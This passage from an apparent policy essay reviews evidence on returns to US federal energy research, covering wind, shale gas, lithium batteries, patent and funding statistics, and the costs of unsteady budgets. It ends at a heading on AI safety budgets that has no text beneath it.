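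The National Academies recommended that the department adopt a consistent method and have outsiders check the results. A later Academies committee began adapting the matrix to estimate the future benefits of research still under way. In 2009 the department adopted a method for studying the past results of its renewable energy and efficiency programs. *New Benefit-cost Methodology For Evaluating Renewable And Energy Efficiency Programs* (Ruegg and Jordan, 2010) presents this method as an extension of the 2001 approach. It groups related technologies into clusters so that a study can cover more of a program, or all of it, which makes it harder to pick only the successes.

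Wiser and Millstein's *Evaluating the economic return to public wind energy research and development* compares federal spending on wind research with the benefits of American wind farms built from 1976 to 2017, over the farms' whole working lives. It counts cheaper energy and better health from cleaner air as benefits, and discounts at 3 percent a year. The net benefit is $31.4 billion, or about $18 for every dollar spent, which implies a discounted cost of a little under $2 billion.

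Their other methods and assumptions give returns of $7 to $21 per dollar. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the benefits equal the costs, is 15.4 percent. They also estimate that the wind research avoided 1.5 billion metric tons of carbon dioxide but put no dollar value on it.

We can't compare this result directly with the National Research Council's ratios, which leave out health benefits and discounting. But it shows how much the end date matters. The US built most of its wind farms after 2005, so a study with the earlier cutoff would have missed them.

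Wiser and Millstein's study comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy funds and which also managed the department's ballast research. This is a reason to examine the study's assumptions closely, but not to dismiss its result. The most important assumption is how much American research contributed to cheaper turbines. NASA's giant turbines of the 1970s and 1980s were mostly failures, while Danish companies were selling reliable small ones in California by 1985. If Americans could have bought equally cheap turbines from Denmark without any federal research, they would have gained most of the $31.4 billion anyway.

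## Shale gas and lithium batteries: results that took decades

Shale gas made up 1.6 percent of American natural gas production in 2000 and 23.1 percent in 2010. *A Retrospective Review of Shale Gas Development in the United States* (Wang and Krupnick, 2013) traces the boom to federal policies of the late 1970s. The lithium-ion battery took almost as long. An Exxon chemist began the work in 1972, and Sony sold the first commercial version in 1991. Both technologies lost much of their early funding in the 1980s, and other people made them succeed.

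### Federal research on eastern shale

Shale is hardened mud. It can hold a lot of natural gas, but its pores barely connect, so very little gas flows into an ordinary well. Hydraulic fracturing opens paths for the gas by pumping fluid into the rock at high pressure to crack it, along with sand that keeps the cracks from closing. Oil and gas companies already fractured other kinds of rock in the 1970s but knew little about shale.

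The federal government took an interest because the country was short of gas as well as oil. Price ceilings on gas sold across state lines had encouraged people to use more of it and discouraged companies from looking for it. Undelivered gas grew from 12 percent of interstate demand in 1973 to more than 40 percent in 1978. Kuuskraa and Guthrie, in *Translating Lessons Learned From Unconventional Natural Gas R&D To Geologic Sequestration Technology*, call the outlook at the time "almost crisis-like".

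ERDA started the Eastern Gas Shales Project in 1976 and spent more than $20 million on it. The Department of Energy spent another $137 million, in 1999 dollars, between 1978 and 1992. About two thirds of that was spent in the first five years, so annual spending fell from roughly $18 million to less than $5 million.

The project collected rock samples from 44 wells and tested equipment that the small companies in the region couldn't afford to develop. In its first four years it shared the cost of more than 50 trials of foam fracturing, which needs 75 to 90 percent less water than the usual method. In 1986 the department and its partners drilled a horizontal well in the shale and fractured it in seven separate sections. A horizontal well turns sideways and runs along the layer of gas-bearing rock, so it touches much more of it than a vertical well.

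*The Successful Development of Shale Gas Resources in the United States* (Soeder, 2011) describes a sample from the Marcellus shale in Appalachia that researchers analyzed in 1986 and found to hold 44 to 265 times as much gas as a 1980 national assessment had estimated for shale. The result was published in 1988, but no well proved the Marcellus commercially valuable until 2007. Range Resources, which drilled that well, had turned to the Marcellus after drilling through it to reach deeper rock in 2005, so it may have made the discovery without the federal research.

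### The Gas Research Institute and the tax credit

The gas industry founded the nonprofit Gas Research Institute in 1976. Federal regulators had to approve the small surcharge on interstate gas sales that funded it. Customers paid for the research through their gas bills, and the institute didn't need an annual appropriation from Congress.

Its budget therefore grew while the Department of Energy's shrank. It rose from about $40 million in 1978 to $75 million in 1981, then averaged $120 million a year through the 1980s and $200 million in the 1990s. Most of the money paid for work on pipelines, storage and appliances. Only about 15 percent went to finding and producing gas, but in the 1990s that was about $30 million a year, considerably more than the department had spent on eastern shale even at the peak.

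The institute also took over work the government had dropped. The department ended its program on methane from coal beds in 1982, and the institute ran its own from that year until 1996. It managed research on Michigan's Antrim shale from 1989 to 1995.

Congress also helped producers directly through the Section 29 tax credit, created in 1980. For gas from eastern shale, the credit was 52 cents per thousand cubic feet at first and 94 cents by 1992. Gas sold for between $1.50 and $2.50 during most of those years, so at a price of $2 the credit was worth between a quarter and a half of the gas's price. Producers could claim it through 2002 on gas from wells begun from 1980 through 1992. Congress designed the credit to shrink when oil was expensive, so it helped producers most when oil was cheap and the research budget was most vulnerable.

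Wang and Krupnick found no rigorous study of how much drilling the credit caused. Companies drilled far fewer wells for shale gas and similar resources in 1993 and 1994, after new wells stopped qualifying. This suggests the credit mattered, although some companies had probably hurried to drill before the deadline.

### Mitchell Energy in Texas

The breakthrough came in the Barnett shale near Fort Worth, which the federal project did not cover. Mitchell Energy, a large independent gas company, drilled its first Barnett well in 1981. It had a long-term contract to supply a gas processing plant and a pipeline company, and it expected its shallower fields to decline within about a decade.

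The contract paid well above the market price, which gave Mitchell money to experiment. The company also limited its risk by deepening wells it was already drilling to shallower gas, which it could still produce if the shale produced too little. It deepened 41 wells from 1981 to 1986 and completed 20 of them in the Barnett, but by 1987 it considered only one of those 20 commercial.

Mitchell invested about $250 million in the Barnett from 1981 through 1997, more than the Department of Energy spent on eastern shale, and the project lost money over the whole period. After oil and gas prices fell in 1986, managers cut spending on it to a minimum. In 1995 the pipeline company bought out the contract, and the entire program came into question. Mitchell continued partly because its drilling rigs and processing plant would otherwise have been underused.

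Fracturing accounted for $350,000 to $450,000 of the $750,000 to $950,000 cost of a well. Engineers thickened the water with gel so that it could carry plenty of sand into the cracks. In 1996 they tried a well with much less gel than they thought it required, and it performed very well. The next year they began testing "slick water" fracturing, which uses a lot of water and little sand. They borrowed the method from Union Pacific, which had used it in East Texas sandstone. It cut the cost of fracturing by about half, and the wells produced as much gas at first and more later.

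A study that Mitchell conducted with the Gas Research Institute in 1991 put the amount of gas in the Barnett at less than half the true figure. In 1998 Mitchell hired a geologist who knew that Chevron's estimate was much higher, and a new study in 1999 confirmed that Mitchell's had been too low. Wang and Krupnick think the mistake probably slowed development, so the institute's help was not always an advantage.

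Devon Energy bought Mitchell for $3.5 billion in January 2002 and started drilling horizontal wells. Of the first five, the three in favorable rock each began with more than 3.5 times the output of Mitchell's recent vertical wells. Texas published the production figures in July 2003, and 25 other companies applied to drill more than 100 horizontal wells that year. Gas prices also helped, rising from an average of about $2 per thousand cubic feet in 1998–99 to above $5 for most of 2003 to 2008.

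The boom depended on a combination of methods with different origins, according to Wang and Krupnick.

| Method | Main origin | Use in the Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Foam fracturing | Federal shale project | Tried in the early 1980s, then abandoned |
| Very large fracturing jobs | Earlier work in dense sandstone, some of it with federal money | Standard from about 1985 |
| Slick water fracturing | Oil and gas companies | From 1997 |
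| Three-dimensional seismic imaging, which maps rock with sound waves | Oil industry | From 1994; widespread after 2003 |
| Horizontal drilling | Oil companies, after successes by Elf Aquitaine and British Petroleum | Four attempts by Mitchell from 1991; widespread after 2002 |
| Microseismic mapping, which locates new cracks by the tiny tremors they cause | Federal laboratories and the Gas Research Institute | Failed in 1995 and 1997; worked by about 2000 |

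### Who deserves the credit

In *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From* (2012), Trembath, Jenkins and colleagues argue that federal programs were essential from the first laboratory work to commercial production. They wrote it for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors public investment in new technology. Wang and Krupnick agree that the government started the process, but they give Mitchell the main role in the Barnett and emphasize gas prices and property rights.

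A company that invents a better way to fracture rock can rarely stop its competitors from copying it, which was one of the government's reasons for paying for the research. But in the United States, landowners usually own the gas beneath their land, so a company can profit from its invention by leasing the gas cheaply before anyone knows what it is worth. Mitchell Energy profited by leasing land early and then selling the whole company. In 1987 George Mitchell delayed asking the Gas Research Institute for help because he didn't want publicity while he was still acquiring leases.

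The two accounts also disagree about the facts. Trembath and colleagues say the institute's microseismic data was particularly useful to Mitchell throughout the 1990s, and they count the horizontal well the institute helped pay for in 1991 as a success. Wang and Krupnick report that the first two mapping tests failed, and that Mitchell waited seven years before trying another horizontal well. Their account is more detailed and convincing. Microseismic mapping was important to the later boom, but it started working only after slick water had made the Barnett profitable.

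Both accounts rely heavily on Dan Steward, a geologist and former Mitchell executive. In his 2007 book, Steward repeatedly calls the pipeline contract critical. In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute, he said of the Department of Energy's role, "DOE started it, and other people took the ball and ran with it." He also said that the high contract price and the tax credit together had made shale gas possible. Yet Mitchell more than doubled its yearly drilling in the Barnett around the time new wells stopped qualifying for the credit.

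Trembath and colleagues test their explanation by comparing the United States with Russia, China and Poland, which had shale and active oil and gas industries but no comparable public research. None of the three developed shale gas first. But in most countries the state owns the gas underground, and some also hold its price far below the market level, so the comparison supports Wang and Krupnick's explanation just as well.

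The strongest argument for the federal project is that it encouraged Mitchell to try shale at all. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *New Investigation Finds Decades of Government Funding Behind Shale Revolution*, Steward recalled a company geophysicist pointing out that the Barnett looked like the eastern shale the government had already studied. But the resemblance was limited. Foam fracturing did not work well in the Barnett, and the wells produced gas at different rates from those in the East.

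### The 2001 verdict on gas shales

The National Research Council had already judged the eastern shale program a success in its 2001 study. Wang and Krupnick report that the council credited the program with half of the additional shale gas from Appalachia and 10 percent of the additional gas from Michigan and the Fort Worth area. The council did not explain which federal methods had helped in Fort Worth. It also rated the department's influence on horizontal drilling and three-dimensional seismic imaging as absent or minimal.

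Annual shale gas production grew from 70 billion cubic feet in 1978 to 380 billion in 1998, and a projection from the time of the study put it at 800 billion in 2010. The United States produced almost 5 trillion cubic feet that year, about six times the projection.

At an assumed price of $3.50 per thousand cubic feet in 1999 dollars, the gas produced in 2010 alone yielded about $3 billion in net revenue, which the committee counted as 17.5 percent of sales. A 10 percent share for the federal program would be $300 million, half of the roughly $600 million the committee credited to it for 1978 through 2005. Even a 1 percent share would repay the department's $137 million in about five years of production at that level. Most of the spending came three decades earlier, and discounting for that delay would more than double the repayment time, but the program would still look like a good investment.

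This calculation doesn't establish the right share. In February 2011 NETL, the Department of Energy's fossil fuel laboratory, credited $92 million of federal research with technical contributions to the boom. That sum is probably the cost of the eastern shale program, unadjusted for inflation. It leaves out the tax credit, the Gas Research Institute's spending and Mitchell's $250 million, so comparing it with the value of all the gas would greatly exaggerate the return.

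### Lithium batteries

Stanley Whittingham, a British chemist, joined Exxon in 1972, when the company was looking for energy sources other than oil. He found that lithium ions could slip between the layers of titanium disulfide and back out without destroying the crystal. This process, called intercalation, makes a battery rechargeable. As the battery discharges, lithium ions move from one electrode to the other inside it while electrons travel through the external circuit, and charging sends both back.

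Whittingham described the battery in Science in 1976, and Exxon made some small cells for watches and clocks. The battery gave a little over two volts, but one electrode was lithium metal. Repeated charging grew whiskers of lithium that could reach across the battery, cause a short circuit and start a fire. Exxon ended the work in the early 1980s and licensed the technology. Oil prices were falling by then, and the market for the batteries looked small for a company of Exxon's size. Exxon also withdrew from the Colony oil shale project in the same period.

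John Goodenough, an American physicist, moved to Oxford in 1976 from an MIT laboratory funded by the US Air Force. He reasoned that a metal oxide would give a higher voltage than a sulfide, and in 1980 he and his colleagues published results for lithium cobalt oxide, which gave about four volts. A battery's energy is its charge multiplied by its voltage, so the higher voltage nearly doubled the energy for the same charge.

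Cobalt oxide also had the advantage of already containing lithium, so a manufacturer could assemble the battery uncharged and did not need lithium metal for the other electrode. In Japan, Akira Yoshino of the chemical company Asahi Kasei read the Oxford paper, paired Goodenough's material with carbon, and had a much safer working battery by 1985. Sony began selling its own version in 1991. An early use was in portable video cameras, because buyers would pay a lot for a lighter camera that ran longer. The batteries became cheap enough for cars only much later. Whittingham, Goodenough and Yoshino shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

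Exxon's part in this history is evidence about company research, not federal crisis funding. Like other companies, Exxon cut its energy research as oil got cheaper. This history doesn't show that cuts to public research funding are harmless, because Goodenough made his discovery at a university, and Harwell, a British government laboratory, took on the patent when Oxford did not.

The US government also paid for battery research. The National Research Council included advanced batteries for electric vehicles among its efficiency case studies, but it found almost no economic benefits from transportation research through 2005. The lithium batteries that eventually made electric cars practical had matured in cameras, phones and laptops instead.

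### How the work survived

Published results were important to both technologies. Yoshino could start from a paper by a laboratory on another continent, and Sony did not depend on Exxon staying in the battery business. In 1983 a Mitchell geologist searching the literature on the Barnett found a University of Texas master's thesis that identified a major fault where the company was drilling. An article by two Illinois geologists later helped Mitchell understand how heat had affected the rock.

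The federal shale project also left a large public record. Long (2007), in *DOE's Unconventional Gas Research Programs 1976-1995*, describes how an enormous quantity of data was widely distributed, although the subject interested few people at the time. Publication costs little compared with drilling, and it protects at least some of the work from a budget cut, but published data could not replace experience. Mitchell's engineers met with Union Pacific's staff and studied their well data before trying slick water, and Mitchell's company corrected its estimate of the gas only after hiring someone who knew Chevron's work. Terry Engelder, a geologist who did federally funded research on shale in the late 1970s, told the Breakthrough Institute that Mitchell had also "raided" the eastern project for help.

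Shale gas needed far more money than batteries did when federal funding was low, because each experiment meant fracturing another well. The surcharge, the tax credit and Mitchell's pipeline contract all provided money without an annual vote in Congress. The contract ended in 1995, the surcharge began to phase out in 1998, and the last tax credits ran out in 2002, by which time Mitchell had made the Barnett profitable.

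Small markets also helped shale gas and lithium batteries develop. Companies had sold gas from eastern shale since the 1920s, so the federal project was improving an existing business. Lithium batteries had a market in cameras. Synthetic fuel plants had no such market, because motorists would not pay extra for gasoline made from coal.

### Abandoned work

We know about these two histories because they ended well. The history of a successful technology nearly always includes early research, a discouraging period and a few people who persisted. Failed technologies often have the same history, but few people write about them. Wang and Krupnick warn against drawing strong conclusions about research policy from their single case.

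The National Academies found that a few "home runs" produced most of the benefits of the programs they studied, as also happens in company research, and that nobody could have picked these successes in advance. This is an argument for funding many different projects, but the cost of the failures must also be counted, so shale gas should be judged together with everything else the government began at the same time.

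Such a comparison would include, for example, magnetohydrodynamics, the method of generating electricity that Congress kept funding until 1993. Nobody has built a commercial power plant that uses it, although it received federal money over almost the same years as eastern shale and cost about seven times as much. Congress added $430 million of that without a request from the Department of Energy, after studies had shown that the technology would not be competitive even if it worked.

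## Statistical studies of funding, patents and researchers

Histories of shale gas and lithium batteries mostly describe successes. Economists can avoid some of this bias toward success by counting every patent or scientific article in a field over several decades, including the many that did not succeed, and comparing the totals with government and company spending.

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, in exchange for publishing how it works. Most patents have little commercial value, and some inventors prefer to keep their work secret. Patent counts are therefore a fair measure of how much people invent but a poor measure of how useful their inventions are.

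### Patents and spending rose and fell together

*Underinvestment* (Margolis and Kammen, 1999) compared American energy patents with total public and private spending on energy research from 1976 to 1996. In 1996 dollars, spending rose from $7.6 billion in 1976 to $11.9 billion in 1979, then fell to $4.3 billion in 1996. The number of energy patents granted each year rose from 102 in 1976 to 228 in 1981, then fell to 54 in 1994. Across the whole economy, research spending roughly doubled over the same period and patents rose by more than half, so Americans had not become less inventive in general. Margolis and Kammen concluded that the cuts had significantly reduced innovation in energy.

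*US energy research and development* (Nemet and Kammen, 2007) found a similar correlation, notably in wind and solar power, using several measures of patenting. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (Kammen and Nemet, 2005) describes an exception. Patents for fuel cells, which make electricity from a fuel such as hydrogen without burning it, rose from 47 in 1994 to 349 in 2001, although federal funding fell by 17 percent. The number of patents followed the share prices of fuel cell companies more closely than public spending, so inventors apparently didn't need a growing federal budget when investors were enthusiastic.

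The main problem with the correlation is that oil prices could have driven both spending and patents. When oil is expensive, a company expects to sell more solar heaters and has a reason to invent a better one, and Congress has a reason to fund solar research. When oil gets cheap, both lose interest. Spending and patents would then rise and fall together even if the federal money had no effect. Margolis and Kammen's spending figures make the problem worse because they include research by companies, which were responding to the same prices as inventors.

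Their international figures also suggest that the cuts had a common cause across countries. Ten of the industrial countries they examined did nearly all of the group's government-funded energy research. Between 1980 and 1995, the combined energy research budgets of these ten fell by 39 percent, and only Japan and Switzerland increased theirs. Germany also made sharp cuts, which Ronald Reagan's views on markets can't explain.

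The timing also gives reason to doubt that public research produced most of the inventions. Margolis and Kammen counted patents by the year the government granted them, on average about two years after application. The 1981 peak therefore reflects applications from around 1979, when spending also peaked. If public research had been the main source, applications should have peaked several years after spending.

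### The effect of energy prices

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, Popp (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to estimate how inventors respond to energy prices. He sorted the patents by technology and by year of application, which is closer to the date of the research than the grant date is. He measured each field as a share of all American patent applications so that a change in patent law or a general rise in patenting would not be mistaken for growing interest in energy.

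In *Lessons From Patents* (2003), Popp reports that the long-run elasticity of energy patents with respect to energy prices was 0.354. This means that a permanent 10 percent increase in prices would eventually raise patenting by about 3.5 percent, and a doubling would raise it by about 28 percent. More than half of the effect of a price change came within five years.

Solar patenting responded far more strongly than this average. Inventors filed 10 successful solar patent applications in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. (Margolis and Kammen found only 102 patents for all kinds of energy in 1976, because they searched for pairs of words in titles and would have missed a patent called "Solar cell".) By Dooley's figures, the government spent only about $32 million in 2005 dollars on all renewable energy research in 1974, so federal money probably had little to do with the first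 jump. In a 1999 draft of the study, Popp suggested that inventors already had some of these ideas and took them "off the shelf" once energy prices made them worth selling.

Patenting in most fields also peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp thinks inventors were running out of easy improvements. To test this, he looked at how often later patents cited earlier ones, since a useful invention gives other inventors something to build on. After adjusting for the number of later patents that could have cited them, he found that newer energy patents tended to attract fewer citations than older ones. The drop in patenting began under Carter, when federal support was near its highest. This counts against another explanation Popp considered, that political support had weakened, and against the idea that federal budgets were driving most of the patenting.

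In a 1999 draft, Popp tried to separate the effect of federal research spending on patents from the effect of energy prices, because prices influenced both patents and government budgets. He predicted each year's federal budget from the previous year's budget and the president's party, and used the prediction in place of the actual budget. This method works only if the president's party affects patents solely through the research budget. But Reagan took office around the peak in energy prices and changed other energy policies.

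Popp's estimate of the effect of federal spending was positive when he included his measure of the usefulness of earlier patents and negative when he left it out. His results therefore do not settle whether the federal money helped. The evidence that private inventors responded to prices is much stronger, because the surge in 1973–75 was so large and fast.

Popp's later work suggests that at least some of these inventions were valuable. In 13 industries that use a lot of energy, the median patent eventually saved $14.5 million worth of energy, while companies spent an average of $2.25 million on research for each patent. He warns against applying these figures to industries that use less energy and therefore have less to save. According to Kammen and Nemet, federal energy patents from 1970 to 1997 received only 68 percent as many citations as the average American patent. They blame energy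 companies for neglecting the government's inventions, but the inventions may also have been less useful.

### Markets and lasting knowledge

Energy patents grew quickly in the 2000s while public research budgets stayed low, so spending and patents no longer moved together. *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies* (Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur, 2012) covers about 73,000 patents from around the world from 1970 to 2009. Solar patents grew by an average of 13 percent a year from 2004 to 2009, and wind patents by 19 percent.

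Bettencourt and colleagues explain this with a model that combines research and markets:

P = P₀ × R^α × C^β

P is the cumulative number of patents, R is cumulative public research spending, and C is cumulative production, which stands in for the size of the market and the private investment that comes with it. P₀ is a constant. The exponents α and β are elasticities, and the last two columns of the table show what they imply for P.

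| Technology | α (research) | β (market) | Doubling research | Doubling production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells, worldwide | 0.22 | 0.41 | 16% more patents | 33% more patents |
| Wind, worldwide | 0.51 | 0.30 | 42% more patents | 23% more patents |
| Coal, United States | 0.18 | 0.43 | 13% more patents | 35% more patents |

Markets matter more than public research for solar and coal, while research matters somewhat more for wind. The model multiplies the effects of markets and research, so each makes the other more productive. Government spending on solar research in 1978 would still be helping inventors when the German market grew rapidly in the 2000s. If this is right, crisis funding can bring benefits decades later, and a gap in funding does less damage than one might expect.

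The model has an R² above 0.98 for all three technologies, meaning that it accounts for more than 98 percent of the variation in patents. Such a close fit is less impressive for running totals, which can only go up. Denver's total rainfall since 1970, for example, would probably track the total number of solar patents quite closely too. Bettencourt and colleagues also fitted yearly growth rates, which is a harder test.

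Their claim that knowledge persists has a similar weakness. The model never subtracts anything from past research, so it assumes that old knowledge keeps its value. The good fit shows this assumption is compatible with the data, but a model in which knowledge slowly decayed might fit about as well.

It is also unclear whether markets caused the patents. For wind, the model works best when it compares patents with production three or four years later. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that companies plan large wind farms well ahead and invent in anticipation. But the inventions may also have made turbines good enough to sell. Studies of solar costs independently support the conclusion that markets matter.

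### Public research and scientific articles

Scientific articles are a more direct result of public research than patents are, so studying them is one way around the problem with oil prices. In *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development* (2016), Popp combined data on articles about alternative energy with data on government research spending, then traced which articles were later cited in American energy patents.

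He found that an additional $1 million of government funding led to one or two additional articles, some as much as ten years later. Inventors then needed more time to make use of them. So a budget that peaked around 1980 could still have been leading to new articles at the end of the decade. This may be why Gerali found so many publications on synthetic fuels after 1982–83.

Long lags between funding and publication also make it easy to misjudge a cut. Articles keep appearing for several years after the funding ends, so the cut seems harmless at first. By the time articles become scarce, a new administration may be in office, and people may blame something else. For the same reason, a correlation between spending and patents in the same year is very weak evidence of what public research achieved.

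Popp's figures are weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because governments may give money to fields that scientists already find promising, and those fields would have produced more articles anyway. Article counts also don't measure how much working technology the funding produced. The National Research Council's most valuable examples, such as the refrigerator compressor, came from small engineering contracts that might not have produced many articles.

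### Grants to small companies

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) came closer to an experiment by using differences in state funding. The Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies, and some states add their own money when a local company wins one. Two similar companies working on the same problem can therefore have different budgets just because they are in different states. This let Myers and Lanahan separate the effect of the money from the promise of the technology.

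The researchers also wanted to count spillovers, the inventions that other people make because of the funded research. Citations miss many of these, because an inventor may learn something useful without citing its source. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers matched the wording of the department's grant announcements to categories of patents. They could then look for additional patents in those categories, whoever filed them.

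For every patent by a company that received a grant, other inventors produced about three more. A program that spent $4 million for each patent by its grantees would therefore be spending about $1 million for each patent it caused. Many of the additional patents were in technologies quite different from the ones the department was trying to support. About 60 percent of all the additional patents were in the United States. The other 40 percent were abroad, which fits the history of solar cells, where other countries profited from American research.

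This is good evidence that public energy research can cause invention, but it comes from small grants. There is no reason to expect that each patent from a large project like the Clinch River reactor led to three more. The study also counts patents without measuring their value.

The grants are still a subject of policy debate. In *America's Seed Fund*, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that the program is integral to the country's energy innovation system because the awards can stimulate related work by other firms.

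### Unexpected changes in appropriations

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied how federal research affects the whole economy in *The Returns to Government R&D*, a working paper revised in December 2025. They examined appropriations since the Second World War for five agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. They used the historical record to identify large changes in appropriations that were mostly unexpected and, as far as they could tell, not a response to anything else that affects productivity. Productivity here means how much businesses produce from a given amount of labor and equipment.

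Such a method has to exclude the effects of oil shocks, which raised energy appropriations and hurt the economy at the same time. A comparison that ignored them could make research look harmful to the economy.

Productivity rose slowly after an unexpected increase in nondefense research, and the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. An increase that added 1 percent to the government's research capital (the accumulated value of its past research) eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Part of this gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same period. Excluding the effect of infrastructure, the gain was about 0.11 percent, or 0.06 percent for a 1 percent increase in nondefense research capital alone.

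These small percentages imply a very high return. Suppose the economy produces $1,000 a year. Nondefense research capital has averaged 3.9 percent of annual output, so it would be worth $39. Adding 1 percent to it would cost 39 cents and raise output by 0.06 percent, or 60 cents a year, a return of about 150 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent. They found little evidence that defense research had a similar effect within 15 years.

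We can't assume that energy research did as well, because most of the additional nondefense money went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health. If the moon program and medical research earned an excellent return, energy research could have earned a poor one without changing the average much. Estimating an effect 15 years after an appropriation is also difficult, because so much else happens in the meantime.

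The data for a separate study of energy now exist. *A Narrative Analysis of Federal Appropriations for Research and Development* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, updated February 2026) covers every account that funded research at the five agencies in fiscal years 1947–2019. But energy funding had only a few large swings in that time, and the biggest was a response to oil prices.

### Whether unsteady funding does harm

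A government could fund useful research and still waste much of the money by raising the budget too fast and then cutting it. None of these studies compares a steady budget with an unsteady one of the same total size. Beth-Anne Schuelke-Leech's 2014 article covers volatility in federal energy research funding, but volatile funding doesn't prove that researchers achieved less.

Research is likely to have adjustment costs, the losses from changing a budget quickly, because most research spending pays for people and scientists take years to train. In a 1998 paper, the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on wages to show that when the government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher pay for scientists and engineers who were already working. He calculated that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high.

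Suppose a research budget doubles in three years but the number of qualified researchers grows by only 60 percent. If salaries are the only cost and the government spends all the money, average pay must rise by 25 percent, and the country pays twice as much for 60 percent more research. Companies that receive no federal money have to match the higher wages, so they may do less research of their own.

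Other evidence suggests that this problem shrinks over time. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increases in nondefense appropriations led to more science and engineering doctorates and more people working in research. Private research spending also rose slightly, whereas Goolsbee's argument implies that it would fall. Kammen and Nemet compared several large federal programs, including Project Independence, and likewise found little sign that they displaced other research. Project Independence is a weak example, though, because high oil prices would have raised company spending on energy research anyway.

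The two findings are compatible if wages rise first and the supply of researchers catches up later. That delay would be a particular problem for crisis funding. A student who chose energy research after the 1973 embargo and spent six years in training would have started work around 1980, just before the cuts.

Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen described a similar pattern in health research. The budget of the National Institutes of Health doubled between 1998 and 2003, then stopped growing. They argued in 2009 that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused serious problems for researchers, particularly young ones. Laboratories had taken on more students and junior scientists while the budget was growing, and many of them then needed their own grants when there was no new money. Freeman and Van Reenen thought this would discourage young people from choosing a career in science.

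Energy funding changed more sharply than health funding. Kammen and Nemet estimate that annual health funding rose by $13.3 billion to a peak of $28.4 billion in 2002 dollars, a little less than doubling. It then mostly stopped growing, while energy research funding roughly tripled and then fell by more than half. But many energy engineers could move to oil companies, utilities or defense work, and may have found new jobs more easily than biologists trained to run university laboratories.

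Popp's research on scientific articles suggests otherwise. In a 2018 presentation, he reported that adjustment costs from large funding increases were "of little concern at current levels of public energy R&D support". He found no sign that each additional dollar produced fewer articles as budgets grew. Articles received fewer citations when they had more competition, which suggests a drop in quality, but the effect was small.

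This is the most relevant evidence on the subject because it concerns energy research directly, and it weakens the case that fast growth is wasteful. It seems to conflict with Popp's earlier finding that energy patents attracted fewer citations over time. Both could be true, since scientists may run out of things to study more slowly than inventors run out of things worth patenting. Popp also limited his conclusion to funding levels at the time he wrote, which were well below those of the late 1970s. Articles also provide little evidence about the riskiest part of the boom, the rush to build full-scale plants.

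A funding increase that causes no trouble may still be followed by a damaging cut. A laboratory's closure would add few articles to a database, and a study of how much each additional dollar produces can miss the effects of trained people leaving.

### How knowledge is lost

Economists treat useful knowledge as a stock that research adds to and time reduces. Popp's 2003 paper gives a formula for it:

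K = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s+1))) × PAT(s)

PAT(s) is the number of patents from s years ago, β₁ is the rate at which they lose their value, and β₂ is the rate at which people learn about them. Each patent counts for more as people learn about it, then for less as it loses value. With illustrative values of 0.1 for β₁ and 0.25 for β₂, a new patent would count for 22 percent of its full value, rise to 48 percent after four years and fall to 13 percent after twenty.

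Arnulf Grubler and Gregory Nemet attribute the depreciation of energy knowledge to staff turnover as well as obsolescence. A solar cell design from 1978 becomes obsolete when someone invents a better one, which a steady budget wouldn't prevent and might even speed up. But when budget cuts drive out the only engineers who know how to run a particular process, the lost knowledge is a direct result of the cuts.

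Published designs can survive a budget cut, as the lithium battery's did, but skills are harder to preserve. Nobody has a good estimate of how much skill American energy research lost in the 1980s, partly because some people who lost their jobs presumably continued in the field elsewhere.

### An invented example

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. A government with 100 units to spend on research over ten years could spend 10 a year, or 20 a year for four years and 3.33 a year for the remaining six.

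If results are proportional to spending and knowledge lasts forever, the two plans produce the same amount, so unsteady funding does no harm.

If results grow with the square root of spending, so that four times the money produces only twice the results, the steady plan yields 10 × √10, or 31.6. The uneven plan yields 4 × √20 + 6 × √3.33, or 28.8, which is about 9 percent less. It yields less because an additional unit of spending achieves less in the high-spending years than it would in the low-spending years.

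Finally, suppose that 10 percent of all knowledge disappears each year. After the ten years, the stock of knowledge is 20.6 under the steady plan and 16.7 under the uneven plan, about 19 percent less. This is partly because the uneven plan produced most of its knowledge early, so more of it has had time to disappear.

Reversing the order shows how much timing matters. The table gives what remains after ten years, with the steady plan set to 100 in every column.

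| Plan | Proportional results, no loss | Square-root results, no loss | Proportional results, 10% loss | Square-root results, 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 10 a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Boom first: 20 for four years, then 3.33 | 100 | 91 | 80 | 81 |
| Boom last: 3.33 for six years, then 20 | 100 | 91 | 121 | 102 |

If results rise with the square root of spending and some of them are lost each year, a budget with the boom at the end leaves 2 percent more than steady spending, while one with the boom at the start leaves 19 percent less. The two budgets are equally uneven, and on average they leave about 8 percent less than steady spending. Unevenness therefore accounts for a little less than half of the 19 percent shortfall, and spending the money early accounts for the rest.

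Spending early can make sense because people can use the knowledge sooner. If results grow with the square root of spending and knowledge losses are 10 percent, the average stock of knowledge over the ten years is 5 percent higher under the early boom than under the steady plan, and 24 percent lower under the late boom. The early boom therefore suits a country that fears an embargo in year five, but not one that needs the technology in year ten or expects to use it for decades afterward.

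The example leaves out wages, training and staff losses, which would make sudden changes more expensive. It also assumes that the government could have chosen the steady plan, but before the embargo Congress had shown little interest in spending much on most kinds of energy research. If the realistic alternative was 3.33 units a year for the whole decade, the early boom still leaves 41 percent more knowledge at the end, and an average of 82 percent more over the decade, for three times the money.

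## AI safety budgets compared with the energy case

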